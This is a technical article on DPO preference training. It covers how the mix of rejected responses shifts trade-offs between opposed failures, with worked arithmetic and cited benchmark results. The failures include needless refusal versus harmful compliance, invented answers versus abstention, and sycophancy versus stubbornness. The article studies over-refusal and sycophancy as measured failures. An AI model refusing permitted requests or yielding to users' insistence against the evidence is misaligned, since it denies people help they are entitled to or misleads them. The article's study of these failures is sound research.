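# Measuring trade-offs between failure modes when language models are trained on preference data

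## Preference pairs, opposed failures and the trade-off between them

After its first stage of training, a language model can continue almost any text, including text nobody would want from an assistant. Developers then train it on examples of the behavior they want. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example responses, usually one for each prompt. Preference training instead uses preference pairs, each made up of a prompt and two responses. A person or another model marks one response as chosen and the other as rejected, and training makes the chosen response more probable relative to the rejected one. This is practical because it is often easier to say which of two responses is better than to write an excellent one.

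Suppose a shop owner asks which shoplifting methods to look out for. The chosen response describes the common methods and how staff can spot them. The rejected response could be any of these:

- a refusal to discuss theft at all;
- an answer that drifts into coaching thieves on how to get past the shop's security;
- a fluent answer built around a police study that does not exist.

All three are worse than the chosen response but have little else in common, and the refusal and the coaching err in opposite directions. A preference dataset holds thousands of such pairs, and its rejected mix is the share of each kind of rejected response. Two datasets can have the same prompts and chosen responses but different rejected mixes. If every rejected response is a refusal, the model gets no training examples in which an over-obliging answer is rejected.

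### The DPO loss

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced a widely used way to train on such pairs, known as DPO. Training adjusts the model to minimize this quantity:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\log\rho(y_w)-\log\rho(y_l)]\big)\Big],\qquad \rho(y)=\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,/\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

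The symbols have these meanings:

- $\mathcal{D}$ is the preference dataset, and $\mathbb{E}$ takes the average over its pairs.
- $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the chosen response ("w" for winner) and $y_l$ the rejected one ("l" for loser).
- $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with adjustable parameters $\theta$, gives to response $y$ after prompt $x$.
- $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy that is usually the model as SFT left it.
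- $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.
- $\beta$ is a positive constant that sets how strongly training holds the model to the reference.

The ratio $\rho$ is the model's current probability for a response divided by its probability under the reference, which is the model before training. At the start the two probabilities are equal, so both logarithms are zero and the loss on every pair is $-\log\sigma(0)$, about 0.69. If the model then doubles the probability of the chosen response and halves that of the rejected one, the difference between the logarithms becomes $\log 4$, about 1.39. With $\beta=1$ the loss falls to 0.22, which leaves little to reduce. With $\beta=0.1$ it falls only to 0.63, so the model has to move much further from the reference to reach the same loss. A large $\beta$ therefore keeps the model close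 to the reference.

Reward-model training fits a separate network that gives each response a score $r(x,y)$, by minimizing the average of $-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$ over the pairs. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty for diverging from the reference model.

Neither loss includes the reason a response was rejected. The refusal, the coaching and the invented study would all enter the formula as $y_l$, so the model can learn how they differ only from the texts themselves and from how often each kind appears. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, found that the rejected response dominates the DPO loss. The reasons lie in the gradient, which the next section covers.

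### Opposed failures

A failure mode is a nameable type of bad response with a measurable rate. Two failure modes are opposed when the easiest way to reduce one increases the other.

Refusal is the best-studied case. A model can refuse harmless requests, which researchers call over-refusal, or comply with harmful ones. In *OR-Bench*, Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) gave 32 models about 1,000 harmless prompts that several leading models had refused, along with 600 toxic ones. Models that refused more of the toxic prompts also tended to refuse more of the harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) audited 21 open-weight models and found almost no correlation (−0.032) between over-refusal and harmful compliance.

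These results conflict less than they seem to. Cui and colleagues counted refusals on both kinds of prompt, so any general tendency to refuse raises both numbers. Al Hasan and Biswas counted unsafe content on the harmful side, which a model can avoid without refusing. Models also differ in competence, and comparing them mixes those differences with the trade-off. In the audit, the Indian model Airavata refused 40.70% of harmless prompts and still produced unsafe content for 11.70% of harmful ones, while Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B had rates below 1% for both. Whether two failures are opposed depends on what happens when someone changes a given model to reduce one of them, and a correlation across unrelated models is weak evidence about that either way.

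The same trade-off appears in factual question answering, where a model can invent an answer or decline a question it could have answered. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older o4-mini declined 1% of the questions and got 24% right and 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52% and got 22% right and 26% wrong. If the two models have about the same factual knowledge, declining more often reduced correct answers by two percentage points and wrong answers by 49. Most people would accept that trade-off, but a leaderboard that counts only correct answers ranks o4-mini higher.

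In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) deliberately produced this trade-off by having four frontier models answer each question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. All four models made fewer errors but also gave fewer correct answers.

The trade-off can be much more severe. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, cite an earlier benchmark on which Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct had the lowest hallucination rate when it attempted an answer, but wrongly refused 56.77% of the answerable questions. In their own experiment, 599 participants were more satisfied with invented answers than with refusals, even though they rated the invented answers as less accurate than genuine ones. If people with these preferences labelled preference pairs, they would presumably mark many honest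 refusals as rejected.

A third case concerns how a model responds to pushback. *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (2026) scores two opposed failures separately. It counts sycophancy when the model adopts an answer that only the user's insistence supports, and stubbornness when the model keeps its original answer although the supplied context supports another.

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, measured how often models adopted an answer suggested by the user or by a source described as trustworthy. Half the suggestions were correct answers to questions the model had first got wrong. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 followed the user 21% of the time and the trustworthy source 27%, while its Claude Sonnet 5 followed them 78% and 98% of the time. Opus therefore looks far more robust if only the user's suggestions are measured, but it also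 rejected most of the trustworthy source's suggestions. These differences could simply reflect how readily each model changes its first answer, so Shapira and colleagues also applied remedies for sycophancy to one model at a time. The rates of following the user and the source fell together, with a correlation of 0.87 among the frontier models.

The opposition may depend on the setting as well as the model. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) reports that when a model cannot finish its reasoning, caving and self-correction behave like a single tendency to change the answer, but that they behave like separate tendencies when the model has enough room to finish.

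### Why one rate misleads

A model that refuses every prompt handles every harmful prompt correctly. Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026), in *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, fine-tuned five models only on refusals. Refusal of harmful prompts approached its maximum within a few steps. By step 10, three of the five models were also refusing more than 80% of harmless prompts, and by step 30 all five were. Tests on harmful prompts alone would have shown only the rapid improvement.

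A model can take the same shortcut on factual questions. In *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out that withholding answers at random lowers a model's hallucination rate without improving any of its decisions. They imagine one model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, and another that answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. Over all questions, the first has a lower hallucination rate (0.05% against 8%), but the second has higher accuracy (72% against 4.95%). Neither score shows which model is better at choosing when to abstain, because the second might also get 99% right if it gave only its most confident 5% of answers.

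A single score does not avoid this problem. An abstention counts as a wrong answer in accuracy and as a right one in the hallucination rate. Any other single score must assign it a value in between, and that choice can change how the models rank.

### Operating points and frontiers

The alternative is to keep the rates separate. For refusal, Zbib and colleagues use the benign refusal rate B, the percentage of harmless prompts a model refuses, and the harmful-prompt refusal rate H, the percentage of harmful prompts it refuses. Low B and high H are good, so the two failure rates are B and 100 − H. The second failure rate includes some responses that are not harmful. When the researchers had people read 44 responses that failed to refuse a harmful prompt effectively, 25 were harmful and the rest were half-refusals, confused replies or safe redirections.

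The set of failure rates measured for one model in one setting is its operating point. Four invented models will do to show how such points compare:

| Model | B (%) | H (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ash | 5 | 70 |
| Birch | 12 | 88 |
| Cedar | 20 | 85 |
| Elm | 30 | 97 |

One operating point dominates another if it is no worse on any failure rate and better on at least one. Birch dominates Cedar because it refuses fewer harmless prompts and more harmful ones. On these figures, there is no reason to prefer Cedar, however a developer weighs the two failures. No other pair can be ranked this way. For example, Elm refuses more harmful prompts than Birch, but its refusal rate on harmless prompts is 18 percentage points higher.

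Ash, Birch and Elm make up the tested frontier, the set of measured points that no other measured point dominates. The Pareto frontier is defined the same way, but over all attainable points, measured or not. The tested frontier may fall well short of it. For example, if some untried training run would have given B = 10 and H = 91, Birch is not on the Pareto frontier. Published charts often mark a "Pareto frontier" among the models evaluated, as Al Hasan and Biswas do, but by these definitions it is a tested frontier.

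Suppose Birch's developer releases an update with B = 20 and H = 94. Neither version dominates the other. The update may just refuse more readily, in which case a stricter instruction would have brought the old Birch to the same point. This would be movement along the frontier, which lowers one failure rate by raising another. Or the update may be better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, and no adjustment of the old model could have reached 20 and 94. This would be an outward shift of the frontier, which makes new combinations of failure rates attainable. The two measured points are the same in both cases, so telling the cases apart requires knowing which other combinations the old model could have reached.

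Dominance does not establish an outward shift either. Fanar, an Arabic-centric model in the study by Zbib and colleagues, started at B = 28.8 and H = 74.7. Fine-tuning on a mixture of helpful answers and refusals brought it to 14.0 and 90.0, better on both counts. But adding an off-the-shelf safety filter to the original model, without training the model itself, gave 5.4 and 82.2, which also dominates the starting point. The original Fanar was therefore well short of what was already attainable, so beating it on both rates is weak evidence that the frontier moved.

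More often, neither model dominates. The new model has less of one failure and more of another, which makes it harder to judge whether it has improved. The same study used DPO to train Qwen 7B on 10,000 pairs that ranked a helpful answer above a needless refusal and 10,000 that ranked a refusal above a harmful answer. B fell from 18.6 to 13.7, and H fell from 92.4 to 89.5. With the same recipe, Llama's B rose from 22.0 to 31.3, and its H rose from 92.8 to 96.2.

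On the study's test set of 10,823 harmless and 1,254 harmful prompts, the change in Qwen's refusal rates amounts to about 530 fewer needless refusals and about 36 more harmful prompts that it did not refuse. That is roughly an even trade for someone who thinks one missed refusal is as bad as 15 needless ones. In a service where one prompt in a thousand is harmful, the same change in rates would spare some 1,700 harmless requests for each additional missed refusal, which could easily change that judgement. Neither comparison shows whether the preference data improved the model, or whether the earlier Qwen would have had the same error rates if told to refuse a little less readily.

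## What a rejected response teaches: the loss and a worked model

Developers minimize the DPO loss by gradient descent. The gradient gives the rate at which the loss changes as each parameter increases, and each training step moves every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The gradient for a single pair shows what the rejected response contributes to that movement.

### The gradient of one pair

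Write $m=\log\rho(y_w)-\log\rho(y_l)$ for the pair's margin, the amount by which training has raised the chosen response relative to the rejected one. The loss on the pair is $-\log\sigma(\beta m)$. The slope of $-\log\sigma(z)$ is $-\sigma(-z)$, and the reference model never changes, so only the $\pi_\theta$ terms in the margin depend on the parameters. The chain rule then gives:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\ell=-\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

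The bracket gives the direction of the step, which is the gradient of the chosen response's log-probability minus the gradient of the rejected one's. Components shared by both gradients cancel, so the pair trains the difference between its two responses. The factor $\sigma(-\beta m)$ scales the step. It is ½ for every pair at the start of training, shrinks as the margin $m$ grows, and rises above ½ if the margin turns negative.

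Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, tested this with a trivial feature, the number of bold section headings in a response. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote 5.9 headings on average before training. Fine-tuning it to imitate responses with three headings lowered the average to 4.4. DPO on pairs in which the chosen response had three headings and the rejected response had two raised it to 81.1, and the model turned nearly every word into a heading. Reversing the pairs lowered the average to 1.1, and using pairs with three headings in both responses left it nearly unchanged at 6.1. Imitation of the chosen responses cannot explain the rise to 81.1, because they had fewer headings than the model already wrote.

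So two rejected responses can teach different things even when the chosen response is the same. In *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) give the example of a programming task to return the largest number in a list. The correct code is `max(xs)`. One wrong answer is `min(xs)`, and another is `max(0, max(xs))`, which fails only when every number is negative. They describe each answer by two features. The first is +1 if the answer picks the maximum and −1 if it picks the minimum, and the second is 1 if it adds the needless floor at zero and 0 if it doesn't. The correct answer is then (1, 0), and the wrong ones are (−1, 0) and (1, 1). Subtracting each wrong answer from the correct one gives (2, 0) and (0, −1). Rejecting `min(xs)` therefore trains the model only to pick the maximum, while rejecting `max(0, max(xs))` trains it only to leave out the floor.

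In their simplified model of DPO, which treats such features as fixed, the first step depends only on the average difference over all the pairs. The mix of rejected responses therefore acts as a set of weights in that step. The two examples below illustrate the arithmetic of this step with invented models and are not findings about real ones.

### One prompt with two ways to fail

Suppose a model gives a good answer to a prompt 50% of the time, failure A 30% of the time and failure B 20% of the time. Each response has a logit, a score that the model converts into a probability by exponentiating it and dividing by the sum of all three exponentials. That sum affects both log-probabilities in a pair equally, so it cancels in their difference. Training on a pair with the good answer preferred and A rejected raises the good answer's logit, lowers A's by the same amount and leaves B's unchanged.

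If a share $p$ of the pairs reject A and the rest reject B, the first step adds some amount $s$ to the good answer's logit, subtracts $ps$ from A's and subtracts $(1-p)s$ from B's. With $s=1$, the probabilities become:

| Pairs that reject A | Good answer (%) | A (%) | B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50.0 | 30.0 | 20.0 |
| All ($p=1$) | 81.4 | 6.6 | 12.0 |
| Half ($p=0.5$) | 81.8 | 10.9 | 7.3 |
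| None ($p=0$) | 78.4 | 17.3 | 4.2 |

The share of good answers varies by only 3.4 percentage points across the three mixes, while A goes from about half as common as B to four times as common. The lowest combined failure rate, 17.9%, comes from rejecting A in about 70% of pairs, which leaves A and B equally common.

B becomes rarer even when no pair rejects it, because raising the probability of the good answer lowers the probability of everything else. No mix makes either failure more common than before, so A and B are not opposed. Failures become opposed when a change that helps on one prompt hurts on another.

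### Two kinds of prompt with a shared readiness to refuse

The worked example is a model that can only refuse or comply. Its log-odds of refusing, the logarithm of the refusal probability divided by the compliance probability, are $b+wx$, where $x$ is +0.5 on harmful prompts and −0.5 on benign ones. The model's general readiness to refuse is $b$, and $w$ is how strongly refusal depends on the kind of prompt. With $b=0$ and $w=2$, the log-odds start at +1 and −1, so the model refuses 73% of harmful prompts (H) and 27% of benign ones (B).

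With only two responses, the bracket in the gradient is just the gradient of the log-odds, with its sign set by which response is the chosen one:

- A pair that rejects compliance with a harmful prompt pushes $b$ up by 1 and $w$ up by 0.5, in units of the step size.
- A pair that rejects refusal of a benign prompt pushes $b$ down by 1 and $w$ up by 0.5.

Both kinds of pair make refusal depend more on the prompt, but they pull the general readiness to refuse in opposite directions. If a share $p$ of pairs are of the harmful kind, a step of size $s$ changes $b$ by $s(2p-1)$ and $w$ by $s/2$. With $s=2$:

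| Share of harmful-prompt pairs | Log-odds, harmful | Log-odds, benign | H (%) | B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | +1.0 | −1.0 | 73 | 27 |
| $p=1$ | +3.5 | +0.5 | 97 | 62 |
| $p=0.5$ | +1.5 | −1.5 | 82 | 18 |
| $p=0$ | −0.5 | −3.5 | 38 | 3 |

The gap between the two log-odds grows from 2 to 3 in every case, so all three trained models tell the prompts apart equally well and differ only in $b$. The extra separation shifts the frontier outward, and the mix determines where the model falls on the new frontier. The trained model dominates the original only for shares between 37.5% and 62.5%. Outside that range, the change in readiness outweighs the gain in separation for one of the two kinds of prompt.

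The gain in separation also depends on how differently the model represents the two kinds of prompt. Let $x$ be $+a$ on harmful prompts and $-a$ on benign ones. Each pair still moves $b$ as much as before, but $w$ rises by only $sa$. The gap between the log-odds is $2aw$, so it grows by $2a^2s$, and halving $a$ divides the gain by four. The next table uses the same step size and starts the model with a larger $w$ to keep the starting rates the same.

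| $x$ | Growth of the gap | H/B at $p=1$ | H/B at $p=0.5$ | H/B at $p=0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±0.5 | 1.00 | 97/62 | 82/18 | 38/3 |
| ±0.25 | 0.25 | 96/71 | 75/25 | 29/4 |
| ±0.1 | 0.04 | 95/73 | 73/27 | 27/5 |

In the bottom row, a balanced dataset has almost no effect, while a lopsided one still changes the refusal rates greatly. A question about which household chemicals are dangerous to mix might come from a worried parent or a poisoner. If the model represents the parent's and the poisoner's requests almost identically, preference pairs will mostly raise or lower its willingness to answer both.

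The mix has no effect on separation here only because the two values of $x$ are equally far from zero. If $x$ were instead 1 on harmful prompts and 0 on benign ones, benign pairs would move only $b$, and the gap would grow by $ps$. The mix would then affect separation as well as readiness, and a dataset without harmful prompts would add no separation.

Later steps also reduce the effect of a lopsided mix. In the original model with $x=\pm0.5$, if 90% of the pairs are harmful, the first step makes the model refuse more benign prompts. The benign pairs then have negative margins and gain weight, while the harmful pairs lose weight. With $\beta=1$, the ratio of the harmful pairs' pull on $b$ to the benign pairs' pull falls from 9:1 to about 1.3:1. With $\beta=0.1$ it is still 7.6:1, so the correction is slow. At $p=1$ there is no correction, because there are no benign pairs. A small share of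 opposing pairs may therefore matter more than its size suggests, particularly in long training runs.

### When the chosen response becomes less likely

In the three-response example, a pair always makes its chosen response more probable. Real training often does the opposite, because a language model computes every response with the same parameters, and lowering one response can drag down another. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, work out the effect of one small step. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the chosen and rejected log-probabilities, and let $C$ be a positive constant. Then:

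$$\Delta\log\pi(y_w)\approx C\,(\|g_w\|^2-g_w\!\cdot g_l),\qquad \Delta\log\pi(y_l)\approx C\,(g_w\!\cdot g_l-\|g_l\|^2)$$

The product $g_w\cdot g_l$ is large when the same parameter changes would make both responses more likely. If $\|g_w\|^2=4$, $\|g_l\|^2=9$ and $g_w\cdot g_l=5$, the chosen response's log-probability falls by $C$ and the rejected one's by $4C$. The margin grows by $3C$, so the loss improves even though the chosen response has become less likely. If the two norms are swapped, both responses become more likely, including the failure the developer wanted to remove. Yuan and colleagues find that the rejected response's gradient is often larger, which makes both probabilities fall. They also show, in simplified settings, that the product grows as the two responses share more words.

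The shape of the loss adds to the problem. Cho and colleagues consider a chosen response with probability 0.4 and a rejected one with probability 0.1. The slope of the loss with respect to each probability is inversely proportional to that probability, so taking 0.01 from the rejected response reduces the loss about four times as much as adding 0.01 to the chosen one. This imbalance grows as the rejected response becomes less likely. As its probability approaches zero, so does the loss, whatever non-zero probability the chosen response has.

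They saw this in a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. Under DPO, the log-probabilities of both responses fell, and so did their combined probability. Because probabilities must sum to one, the lost probability went to responses outside the pair. That run repeated 1% of a dataset 100 times, which is much harsher than ordinary training. But in a small artificial task with four responses per prompt, DPO also failed to suppress some of the responses that weren't in any pair.

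Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, studied which responses gain probability by training models on a single prompt with one-word responses. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. They explain this using the model's output layer, which holds a vector for each word. A word outside the pair gains more the better its vector lines up with the chosen word's vector minus the rejected word's. The vectors for "No" and "Never" have much in common, and subtracting one from the other removes most of it. The remaining difference may not point towards "No". In an invented example, suppose one coordinate records how strongly a word denies something, with "No" at 2, "Never" at 3 and "Yes" at −2. The difference is −1, which favors words with negative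 values, such as "Yes".

The same thing happened with full responses. Razin and colleagues had two models generate a pair of responses to each of a set of unsafe prompts. They labeled refusals as preferred over non-refusals and used a reward model to break ties. More than 70% of the pairs contained two refusals. After DPO on these pairs, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT, although nothing in the data rewarded helpfulness. Training on only the pairs with two refusals, or only those with two non-refusals, also reduced refusals. Training on only the 5% of pairs whose responses had the least similar internal representations prevented the drop.

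In the worked model, every pair that rejects harmful compliance makes refusal more likely. These results show that a pair's label does not guarantee even the direction of its effect. A description of the rejected mix should therefore include the chosen response in each pair, since "refusal over compliance" and "refusal over a slightly worse refusal" can have opposite effects on a model.

Several papers agree that the displaced probability can move to undesirable responses, but they describe those responses differently. *DPO-Shift* (2025) attributes the displacement to pairs with similar meanings, and finds that the model ends up favoring responses that are neither chosen nor rejected. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) attributes it to a "squeezing effect" of the rejected term. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) describes that effect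 as probability flowing to whichever response the model already favors most.

The arithmetic of logits makes this plausible. Lowering one response's log-probability on its own reduces that response's logit and raises each of the others in proportion to its current probability, so the most probable of the others gains most. In the three-response example, the chosen response's term cancels this effect exactly. In longer texts, the cancellation becomes inexact once the two responses diverge, because the model is then predicting words that follow different beginnings. Suppressing one failure could therefore strengthen another, such as a stock refusal, if that other failure is already the model's most probable response.

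### How much the rejected response's quality matters

Despite the rejected term's influence, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* that the selection of rejected responses matters much less than the selection of chosen ones. They used a reward model to rank five responses to each prompt, then trained the same 8-billion-parameter model on different pairings. The results below are for prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset and cover two of the five benchmarks. AlpacaEval 2 estimates how often a judge prefers the model's answers to a fixed competitor's, with a correction for length, and TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions.

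| Chosen | Rejected | AlpacaEval 2 | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | | 12.7 | 46.8 |
| Best | High | 33.6 | 58.7 |
| Best | Medium | 34.2 | 59.4 |
| Best | Low | 34.5 | 58.6 |
| Best | Worst | 36.5 | 62.2 |
| High | Worst | 30.9 | 61.3 |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7 | 58.0 |
| Low | Worst | 25.8 | 56.1 |

Changing the rejected response while keeping the chosen one fixed moved the AlpacaEval score by at most 2.9 points, compared with 10.7 points when the chosen response changed and the rejected one stayed fixed. In another comparison, widening the quality gap by using worse rejected responses with the same chosen ones added only 0.8 to 1.4 points. The difference was smaller on TruthfulQA, where changing the rejected response moved the score by 3.6 points and changing the chosen one moved it by 6.1, so the rejected response's effect is not negligible even in these experiments.

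Geng and colleagues give more weight to the gap in quality between the chosen and rejected responses. They paired Qwen models of different sizes in all 21 possible ways and always used the larger model's response as the chosen one. Performance rose with the average gap up to about 0.55 points on a five-point scale, then levelled off. Making the chosen responses better than the trained model's own brought little extra gain. The two studies are compatible if most of Pan and colleagues' pairs already had a gap large enough for performance to level off, but the studies' scales differ too much to check this directly.

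A better chosen response does not guarantee improvement. Geng and colleagues' model got worse when they paired chosen responses from the 72-billion-parameter Qwen with rejected ones from the 14- or 32-billion-parameter version, perhaps because DPO was making two responses less likely that were both better than the model's own. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) reports that preferring a 7-billion-parameter search model's answers over a 3-billion-parameter model's similarly lowered the student's score on a question-answering test by 1.3 points.

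Correctness is also a poor summary of what a pair contains. Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing the Delta*, trained a model on pairs of mathematical solutions in all four combinations of correct and incorrect. All four raised its mathematics score, from about 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0%, including the pairs in which an incorrect solution was preferred to a correct one. On science questions outside the training domain, pairs with an incorrect rejected solution led to better results, but only by about half a point.

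The strongest evidence that the choice of rejected response matters comes from Cai and colleagues. They kept the prompts and the chosen programs fixed and changed only which model wrote the rejected ones, all of which failed at least one test. For a 14-billion-parameter student, replacing rejected programs from an untrained copy of the student with those of a much smaller Llama model raised the pass rate steadily:

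| Share of rejected programs from the smaller model (%) | 0 | 25 | 50 | 75 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rate (%) | 59.7 | 61.6 | 62.0 | 62.7 | 63.3 |

Further training on the chosen programs alone gave 60.9%, and adding gibberish as the rejected response did not improve on that. In another experiment, Cai and colleagues compared rejected programs that had the same author, similar lengths and the same test pass rate, which was the available measure of quality. Selecting the programs to which the student assigned lower probability gave 63.1%, against 61.9% for those to which it assigned higher probability.

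An identity that Pan and colleagues use partly explains this. If the rejected responses are random samples from the model itself, the average gradient of their log-probabilities is zero. The rejected half then cancels out of the first step, and DPO is close to fine-tuning on the chosen responses. In their test, the two methods scored 37.6 and 35.8 on AlpacaEval. The rejected half's contribution to the first step therefore depends on how the rejected responses differ from what the model would have written anyway. For example, a mix in which 60% of the rejected responses are refusals affects a model that refuses constantly differently from one that almost never refuses.

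*Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) adds that the influence of the rejected half of the DPO loss may depend on the data and the stage of training. It separated the two halves and found that the rejected half did not clearly shape results on data like the training set, but did shape them on unfamiliar data later in training.

None of these experiments changed the kind of failure while holding its severity fixed. Pan and colleagues' reward model gives each response one number, so a needless refusal and an invented citation can receive the same score. Their "worst" and "high" tiers may also have contained different proportions of each kind. The theory behind their conclusion has the same gap. If chosen and rejected responses come independently from distributions $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$, the model that minimizes the DPO loss is:

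$$\pi(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

They point out that two rejected distributions can differ widely on responses that are rarely chosen and still lead to similar performance. Those rarely chosen responses are the failures. Return to the model that starts with 50% good answers, 30% A and 20% B, and suppose that imperfect labels make the chosen responses 80% good, 10% A and 10% B. With $\beta=1$, the formula gives:

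| Rejected mix (good/A/B, %) | Good answer (%) | A (%) | B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20/60/20 | 93.0 | 2.3 | 4.7 |
| 20/20/60 | 91.6 | 6.9 | 1.5 |

The change in the mix makes failure A three times as common and cuts failure B by two thirds, while the rate of good answers changes by only 1.4 points. If A is dangerous advice and B is needless refusal, a benchmark that counts only good answers would miss most of the effect, and its results could be used to argue that rejected responses matter little.

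## Experiments with four or five kinds of rejected response

To test whether rejecting a needless refusal teaches a model something different from rejecting an invented answer, researchers need to know which mistake each rejected response makes. *Measuring and Enhancing Trustworthiness of LLMs in RAG through Grounded Attributions* (Song, Sim and colleagues, 2024; presented at ICLR 2025) sorts the rejected responses in its dataset, Trust-Align, into five kinds. *When2Call* (Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara, 2025) bases its rejected responses on four behaviors of models that can use software tools.

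### Trust-Align: five errors in answering from documents

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search system finds documents related to a question and a language model answers from them. Song and colleagues want the model to use only those documents and to cite them for each statement. If the documents support none of the known correct claims, the question counts as unanswerable and the model should refuse, even if it remembers the answer from its training. They distinguish five errors:

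- **Inaccurate answer:** the response misses correct claims that the documents support.
- **Over-responsiveness:** the model answers an unanswerable question.
- **Excessive refusal:** the model refuses an answerable question.
- **Overcitation:** the response includes redundant citations.
- **Improper citation:** the cited documents do not support the statement.

Over-responsiveness and excessive refusal are opposed failures.

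To collect real examples of these errors, Song and colleagues took about 10,000 questions from three public datasets, ASQA, QAMPARI and ELI5. They combined each question with several sets of relevant and irrelevant documents, which gave about 70,000 prompts. They fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7b, a Meta model from 2023, and had it respond to every prompt. It made at least one error in 40,985 responses, and these became the candidates for rejection. GPT-4 wrote the chosen responses from the known correct claims, except for unanswerable questions, where the chosen response was a standard refusal.

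Each candidate received a severity score, the sum of its errors multiplied by these weights:

| Error | Responses with it | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Over-responsiveness | 13,067 | 0.50 |
| Excessive refusal | 8,786 | 0.50 |
| Inaccurate answer | 14,783 | 0.40 |
| Overcitation | 12,656 | 0.34 |
| Improper citation | 9,592 | 0.26 |

The first two errors are either present or absent. The others range from 0 to 1, so a response that covers half of the supported claims gets roughly half of the 0.40. Song and colleagues kept the most severe half of the candidates for answerable and unanswerable questions separately, about 19,000 pairs in all.

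The weights therefore helped determine the mix of rejected responses. A needless refusal scores 0.50, while an answer that misses every correct claim but has perfect citations scores 0.40, so the refusal is more likely to be kept. Selection was done separately for answerable and unanswerable questions, so roughly a third of the final pairs should reject an unsupported answer, the same share as among the candidates.

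### How the Trust-Score works

Song and colleagues evaluate models with a Trust-Score, the plain average of three F1 values. An F1 value is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high only when both are high.

$$\text{Trust-Score}=\tfrac{1}{3}\,(F1_{\text{refusal}}+F1_{\text{answer}}+F1_{\text{citation}})$$

The refusal score is the average of two F1 values, one for refusing the unanswerable questions and one for answering the answerable ones. The answer score is based on the share of the supported correct claims that each answer contains. Dividing the sum of these shares by the number of questions the model answered gives a kind of precision, and dividing it by the number of answerable questions gives a kind of recall. The citation score covers only the questions the model answered and measures how well the citations support the statements.

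The ASQA test set has 948 questions, of which 610 are answerable. A model that answers all of them has a recall of 100% and a precision of 64.3% for answering, which gives an F1 of 78.3. Its F1 for refusing is zero, so its refusal score is 39.2. At the other extreme, LLaMA-3-8b with a prompt that told it when to refuse answered only 1.48% of the questions, yet its citation score was 86.5. Averaging the scores limits the effect of such cases.

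### Leaving out one class of error

On Song and colleagues' own score, models trained on Trust-Align beat the competing methods in 26 of 27 combinations of model and test set. To see which data mattered, they grouped the errors into answer, citation and refusal classes and trained LLaMA-2-7b with one class left out at a time. They also left out the augmented data, the extra document combinations meant to provoke errors.

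The table shows the results on ASQA. For the ablated runs, the last two columns follow from the share of questions answered and the refusal score, which together determine how many questions of each type the model answered.

| Training | Answered (%) | Trust-Score | Citation score | Answerable questions refused (%) | Unanswerable questions answered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 80.2 | 65.4 | 79.6 | 10.5 | 63.3 |
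| DPO, all pairs | 65.3 | 67.5 | 83.9 | 23.3 | 44.7 |
| No answer class | 77.7 | 66.1 | 81.2 | 12.8 | 60.7 |
| No citation class | 77.3 | 66.0 | 81.5 | 13.1 | 60.1 |
| No refusal class | 79.1 | 66.2 | 81.9 | 11.6 | 62.4 |
| No augmented data | 79.4 | 66.0 | 81.2 | 11.3 | 62.7 |

Song and colleagues conclude that every class matters, because the Trust-Score fell whenever one was left out, and that refusal errors are critical for teaching a model when to answer. The table fits the first conclusion but not the second. Leaving out citation errors changed the share of questions answered almost as much as leaving out refusal errors did, and all the reduced datasets produced models close to the one trained by SFT alone.

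The other scores depended no more clearly on the matching class of rejected response. On all three test sets, removing the answer class lowered the citation score more than removing the citation class did. Removing any single class slightly raised the answer score, even when that class was inaccurate answers.

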